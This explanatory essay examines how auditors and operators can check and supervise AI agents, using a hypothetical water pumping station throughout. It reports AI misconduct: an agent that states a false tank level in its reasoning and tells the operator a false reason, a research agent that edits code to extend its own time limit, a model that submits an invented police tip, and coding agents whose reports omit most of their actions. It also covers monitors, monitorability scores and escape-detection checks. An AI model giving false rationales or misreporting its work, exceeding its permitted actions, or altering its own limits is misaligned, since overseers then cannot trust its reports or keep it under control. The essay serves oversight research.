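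The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. It adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, so the order of addition affects the result in the same way.

On a shared server, that order can depend on other customers, because the server processes requests in batches and the batch size affects how the chip splits up each sum. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in September 2025 as the main reason models' outputs vary even when they always take the most probable token. If "start" and "wait" have almost equal scores, the pump agent's choice could depend on how many other customers were using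 the server at the time, and everything it writes after that word may differ too.

Replay is also impossible if the supplier has retired the model and kept no copy. If the supplier has updated the model under the same name, the replay may test a different system without any warning. Outside data can change too. An agent that checked the weather forecast on Tuesday will get a new forecast if the auditor reruns it on Friday, so the replay must use the stored tool results.

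### What identical answers cost

Engineers can make the order of the sums independent of the batch, but the chips then run more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports an overhead of about 34 percent for one improved version and concludes that exact reproduction is a tractable engineering problem. The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) tested 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer, and found that running them all in reproducible mode cut the server's total output by 56 percent.

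Newer designs try to slow only the requests that need reproducible output. *LLM-42* generates text quickly, checks it with a reproducible calculation and goes back if the two disagree. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed for protected requests by filling empty places with padding. It reports that a rival design modelled on *CoRun* took more than three times as long as ordinary shared processing, though it tested its own version of that design, not the original.

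These drawbacks matter more to a supplier with millions of users than to the owner of a pumping station. An agent that decides every 15 minutes would have time to spend 30 seconds on an answer instead of ten. The owner could pay for reproducible processing or run the model on the station's own computers, if the supplier allows it.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against strict determinism and for keeping the variation in models' outputs. An auditor can still use an exact replay to confirm that the record contains the right inputs and model version, and can use repeated runs with random choices to see how often the agent would have acted the same way.

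Neither kind of run can show that the rationale is true, because a faithful copy of the decision will reproduce a false reason as well. To test a suspected cause, the auditor has to remove it and see whether the agent acts differently. If the agent starts the pumps in a share p1 of runs with the cause present and a share p0 with it removed, the effect of that cause is p1 − p0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this measure in OpenAI's tests of reasoning text, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

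### Misleading evidence or a useful lead

Critics of rationales argue that a fluent explanation is worse than none because it gives investigators a reason to stop looking. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 27 recent autonomous-systems papers that used reasoning text, 17 also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. If engineers make that mistake, a court or a water regulator may well make it too. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can scrutinise undermines accountability. A misleading rationale could hide that lack of scrutiny.

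There is also evidence that the decisive influence can come before the text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small programs that read a model's internal numbers. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read the entire text. This supports the critics where the influence is simple. It also suggests that auditors could have another source of evidence if suppliers gave them access to the model's internal numbers.

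Supporters reply that investigators routinely use imperfect evidence. A witness who is mistaken about one thing may still tell them where to look for fingerprints. For the same reason, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI care more about monitorability than about complete faithfulness. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, a reader who knows that step can still follow the rest.

The measurements support much of this reply. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI monitors given only a model's reasoning text did much better than monitors given only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally more informative. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its new reasoning also helped in many tests. A UK AISI report, published in May 2026 before Astra, drew on interviews with 25 experts. Taylor's summary of it describes reasoning text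 as currently the most informative signal for monitoring, although likely to erode.

METR also built a detector to identify, from reasoning text, whether a model had used a clue. It flagged 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that did not. Suppose it worked equally well on the pump agent, and 35 of the agent's 35,040 decisions in a year had an improper cause. The detector would flag nearly all 35, along with about 1,330 decisions that had no improper cause. Only one flag in 39 would be right, so a flag alone would not justify blaming anyone. But at five minutes per record, an auditor could review the flagged decisions in 114 hours, compared with 2,920 hours for all of them.

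A recorded rationale is a useful lead, as its supporters argue, but the critics are right that it does not prove why the agent acted. The two sides still disagree about cases in which the rationale is the only evidence of what the agent intended. For example, an agent that lets the tank fall to 61 percent may have been saving money or may have overlooked the fire reserve, and the sensor log would be the same in both cases.

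### A reason that the sensor log contradicts

Suppose an AI agent runs the pumping station and an auditor finds this record:

| Source | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level sensor L1, 01:59:58 | 81.0 percent |
| Message to the agent, 01:40 | The electricity supply will be off from 05:00 to 08:00 |
| Agent's reasoning text, 02:00:00 | "The tank is at 61 percent, close to the fire reserve. Start both pumps." |
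| Action, 02:00:01 | Start pumps A and B |
| Result, 02:30 | Level 89.0 percent; agent stops both pumps |
| Agent's reply to the operator, 08:10 | "I started the pumps because the tank was low." |

The auditor first checks the sensor. The two pumps together deliver 200 cubic metres an hour and customers use 40, so the tank gains 80 cubic metres in half an hour, or eight percentage points. This matches the recorded rise from 81 to 89 percent. A tank that started at 61 percent would have reached only 69, so the stated reason is false unless the sensor reads 20 points too high throughout. A dipstick measurement could rule out that error.

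Next, the auditor reads the text the agent received and finds the figure 81. The agent therefore either misread the level or gave a reason that had little to do with its choice. If the text had contained 61, the fault would have been in the software between the sensor and the agent, and the rationale would have accurately reported a wrong belief.

To separate these, the auditor replays the decision 30 times with each of three inputs:

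- With everything as recorded, the agent starts both pumps in 27 runs.
- With the level in its reasoning text corrected to 81 percent, as in Jia and Mu's method, it starts both in 26.
- With the message about the electricity supply removed and no reasoning text supplied, it starts both in 3.

Correcting the level changes almost nothing. Removing the message lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop far too large to be chance. The agent was probably filling the tank before the power cut, which was sensible.

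An auditor who believed the rationale would have sent a technician to repair a working sensor. If the auditor had ignored it, the action would have looked sensible and the auditor would have closed the file without learning that the agent writes false tank levels. That fault could cause harm later, for example if an operator relied on the agent's figure during a fire. The rationale was useful because the auditor could check it against the sensor log, the agent's input and the replays. If the supplier had retired the model, the auditor could still have shown that the reason was false, but not what made the pump start.

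### Measuring how much weight a rationale deserves

The evidential weight of a rationale depends on two rates. One is how often the agent gives a particular reason when that reason caused the action, and the other is how often it gives the same reason when something else did. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and:

odds after reading the rationale = odds before × likelihood ratio

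Suppose the agent's rationale cites a low tank for 80 percent of the pump starts that a low tank caused, and for 40 percent of those with other causes. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. If the auditor had thought the two explanations equally likely, a rationale citing a low tank raises the odds of that cause to two to one, a probability of 67 percent. An agent that always cited a low tank would be right whenever that was the cause, but its ratio would be 1, so its rationale would give the auditor no evidence about why the pump started.

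OpenAI's monitorability score multiplies the share of real influences that a monitor detects by the share of uninfluenced runs that it correctly clears, so it covers both kinds of error. Many hint tests measure only the first rate. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96, whereas random guessing would score 0.25. A score on maths problems still does not measure how the agent reports its reasons for running the station's pumps.

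The owner could test whether the agent's recorded reasons show why it acted by adding known causes to simulated nights. Engineers might change the tariff, add a message about maintenance or show the agent last night's settings, then replay each night with and without the change. They would record how often the agent mentioned the added cause, and how often it gave that reason when the cause was absent. They would need to report each kind of cause separately, because Young's rates varied so much between hints.

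Chance can distort these results. If the agent starts the pumps in five of 30 runs with a message and three of 30 without it, the message may have had no effect, in which case the agent is not at fault for failing to mention it. Guan and colleagues keep a case only if its effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. They select cases using 60 percent of the runs and compute the score from the other 40 percent, so that chance differences in the first group don't inflate the score.

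A trial with human investigators would test the critics' main claim, that rationales mislead. Researchers could plant a cause in several hundred pump records and divide the investigators into two groups. Both groups would receive the sensor readings, inputs and actions, but only the second would also receive the agent's reasoning text. If the second group found the planted cause more often, auditors should keep using the text. If it named the wrong cause more often, and with more confidence, auditors should examine the sensor readings and actions first and write down their own explanation before reading the text.

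Suppliers should also test how well each new model makes the same decisions without written reasoning. If its pump settings are just as good, the auditor has little reason to assume that the choice depended on the text.

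## Whether people can supervise such systems in time

The person who has to prevent a road from flooding may have only minutes to act, far less than the months an auditor can spend working out why it flooded. Many rules still rely on somebody to approve an action beforehand or to step in before it does harm.

### The case for a person in charge

The best argument for human supervision is that the other safeguards cover only what somebody thought of in advance. Suppose a warehouse catches fire while the pump planner is letting the water level in the tank fall to save money. The planner has no measurement of the fire, and the level is still within its limits. An operator who hears the sirens can override the planner and fill the tank. The operator can also check a doubtful sensor with a dipstick, and is accountable for the decision.

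European law adopts this argument. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's duty on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
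- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the risks, the setting and the system's level of autonomy, so it does not require a person to approve every action. A stop button can be hard to provide because stopping is not always safe. For example, stopping the pumps that fill a tank is unsafe when the tank is running dry.

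Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. At the pumping station, the supplier could print a warning in the manual, but the water company decides how many alarms one operator handles and how long the night shift lasts.

### Approving, stopping and reviewing

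The timing of supervision determines which harms it can prevent.

| Form of supervision | What the person does | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Allows or refuses every request | Any harm the person recognises in the request | Requests may arrive faster than anyone can judge them |
| Supervision with power to stop | Watches the system and interrupts it | Harm that develops more slowly than the person responds | The person may not notice in time |
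| Review afterwards | Reads the records | A repetition of the harm | The first harm has already happened |

Many products for AI agents combine the first two. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents in these products pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. The paper adds that the industry's own evidence suggests that approval of individual actions is already under strain.

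### No expected next step

An operator can supervise the 64-path pumping script with a printed list of its paths. If the readings lead to path 23, which leaves pump B off until six, and pump B starts at two, the operator can spot the fault without needing an opinion about how to run a water supply.

The planner comes with no such list, so the operator has to check the level, the forecast and the tariff, then judge whether the whole schedule makes sense.

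Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) explain in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users of AI agents delegate discretion as well as action. They cite The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments overran a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who saw only a request to edit a file might well have approved it, since editing files was part of the agent's job.

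A plan gives the supervisor something to compare the system's actions with, as a script would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its requests to take single actions. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may reject some plans as a matter of taste, and most of the single actions are probably harmless.

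*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but participants did not become correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. A plan therefore seems to help most before the work starts, and an agent that keeps revising its plan will keep needing approval.

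### Eighteen seconds for each request

At 200 approval requests an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds to read each one, check the state of the plant and think about what will follow. If one request takes five minutes, more than 16 others arrive while the reviewer is working on it. Giving every request five minutes would take 17 reviewers.

The pump planner makes only four decisions an hour, so one person could examine each for 15 minutes. The difficulty is staying alert through the night when nearly every decision is acceptable. An AI agent that also reads messages, books repairs and edits files could easily make 200 requests.

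Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer is fully reliable for 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until reaching 20 percent. At 18 seconds per request, the reviewer would reach that minimum in less than 20 minutes. When every action went to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when 64 percent of actions were sent for review. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so the simulation shows that requesting more approvals could reduce safety, but not how quickly real people tire.

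### What reviewers catch

Anthropic's announcement also describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A reviewer handling 200 requests an hour would reach 50 in 15 minutes. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval in its product. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that reviewers of technical commands catch most of the dangerous ones.

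Approval worked better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action before it ran blocked 59.6 percent of those seven and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

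Other participants wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the assistant asked.

Two differences probably explain much of the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 percent. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Requests at a well-run pumping station would be more like Anthropic's, because a controller that was wrong a third of the time would not stay in service.

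More time helps if people use it to look for the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it.

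In 79 percent of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at four or five out of five. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent, but their confidence hardly changed. An operator's confidence in a schedule is therefore weak evidence that the schedule meets its requirements.

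Better displays may not solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check an agent's work on the web. In one case, a participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. With a redesigned display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain.

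### Whether there is time to take over

These experiments measured whether people noticed a mistake, which is only the first part of taking over a plant. Supervision with power to stop can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

In the burst-main example described earlier, the tank falls from 80 percent to the 60 percent fire reserve in 120 minutes. Suppose an alarm sounds after ten minutes of unusual outflow, and the duty operator takes 20 minutes to wake up and log in. The operator then needs 30 minutes to work out that the cause is a burst and not a fire, and a crew takes another 45 to reach the valve. That makes 105 minutes, so the crew closes the valve 15 minutes before the tank would reach the fire reserve.

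If the alarm sounds only when the tank falls to 65 percent, 90 minutes have already passed, and the operator and crew have 30 minutes left to do work that takes 95. An earlier alarm would help far more than a faster operator. An overflow allows even less time, so protection against it has to be automatic.

The water company should measure takeover times at its own station. Studies often measure them with drivers in simulators, who are already seated and watching the road, so their results would underestimate how long an operator asleep at home would take.

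### A false report in the logs

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides evidence of how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed. In one case, a model in an automated test was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police website and submitted an invented tip about an unsolved crime.

The Claude model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. A spam filter caught the tip, and the police did not investigate it.

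The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the local broadcaster 6abc, reports that the tip was discovered in Anthropic's test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic had the evidence throughout, so better logging alone would not have shortened the delay.

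Several kinds of monitoring might have done so:

- A rule that paused the test before the model submitted a form to an outside organisation would have prevented the tip. It would need an exception for search boxes, which are also forms.
- An automatic alert for such submissions could have brought the tip to someone's attention the same day.
- A daily random sample would probably have failed. A reviewer who read 1 percent of the runs would have had a 1 percent chance of ever seeing this one.

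A monitor also needs the right trigger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time check that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In the police case, the test was meant to use real websites, so that check might not have triggered.

Searching old records requires machines as well as people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million went on to a second stage. One person spending five minutes on each of these would need about 450 working years, so Anthropic used its model Claude to review them. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that included a January incident, which the company identified only in August.

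Slow detection also gives evidence more time to disappear. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends collecting, retaining and analysing evidence when responding to an incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it suits the pumping station too. Before anyone restarts a misbehaving agent, the operator should save its current plan and anything else that a full decision record needs. An operator who is trying to protect the fire reserve will have no time for this, so the stop button should save these records automatically.

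### Asking people less often

The simplest way to reduce the load is to require approval only for irreversible actions. If four of the 200 hourly requests are for irreversible actions, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each instead of 18 seconds. This also matches what some users want. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students, when participants wanted control depended more on whether an action could be undone than on its stakes.

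A person or program must first decide which actions are irreversible. At the pumping station, an operator can stop a pump that has started but cannot recover the water already lost through a broken main. Yan tested a language model that sorts software tools by their consequences, and in simulation, bans based on its labels missed 14 percent of the tools they should have covered. The wording of an approval request can also obscure what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative approval requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

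Asking people to review fewer actions does not guarantee better decisions either. In a third group in Yan's study, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9 percent of the excessive actions, no better than the participants who reviewed every action.

Automated triage performed much better in Anthropic's experiment, where its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding them as a second check on the same requests would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Triage therefore makes more sense for choosing a few cases that people can review with enough time and context than for filtering requests before the same hurried approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes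 changes to production infrastructure, which would surely include changes to a town's water supply.

Sampling works better for measuring common mistakes than for catching rare ones. Reviewers should sample the raw logs, because agents' own summaries leave out a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that coding agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

Operators also need practice at running the plant by hand. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's classic argument that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need when it fails. A water company could run the station manually one night a month, which would also test the fallback that the cyber security agencies recommend.

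The benefit of having just seen an obvious failure may fade quickly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, but the result is a reason to hold drills often and without warning.

### Field data that would show supervision works

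A station that records no interventions in a year may have had a faultless planner or inattentive operators. The number of approvals is no more informative, since it is highest for a person who approves everything.

The water company could find out by mixing harmful test requests in with the real ones and blocking the plant from carrying them out. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If operators refused 59 test requests in a row, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At one a night, the test would take two months. The results should show how many requests each operator had already handled that shift, because Anthropic's figures suggest that an average would hide the worst hours.

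Unannounced drills could measure how long operators take to notice a burst, understand it and close the valve. The company should compare the slowest responses, not the average, with the time the tank allows. For real incidents, it should publish how long the action went undiscovered and whether a person, an automatic alert or an outsider found it.

It should also count the times an operator stopped the planner and made things worse. If several water companies first required human approval for irreversible actions at randomly chosen stations, they could compare floods, shortages and mistaken interventions there with those at the other stations. Serious floods are rare, so the companies would probably have to rely on near misses.
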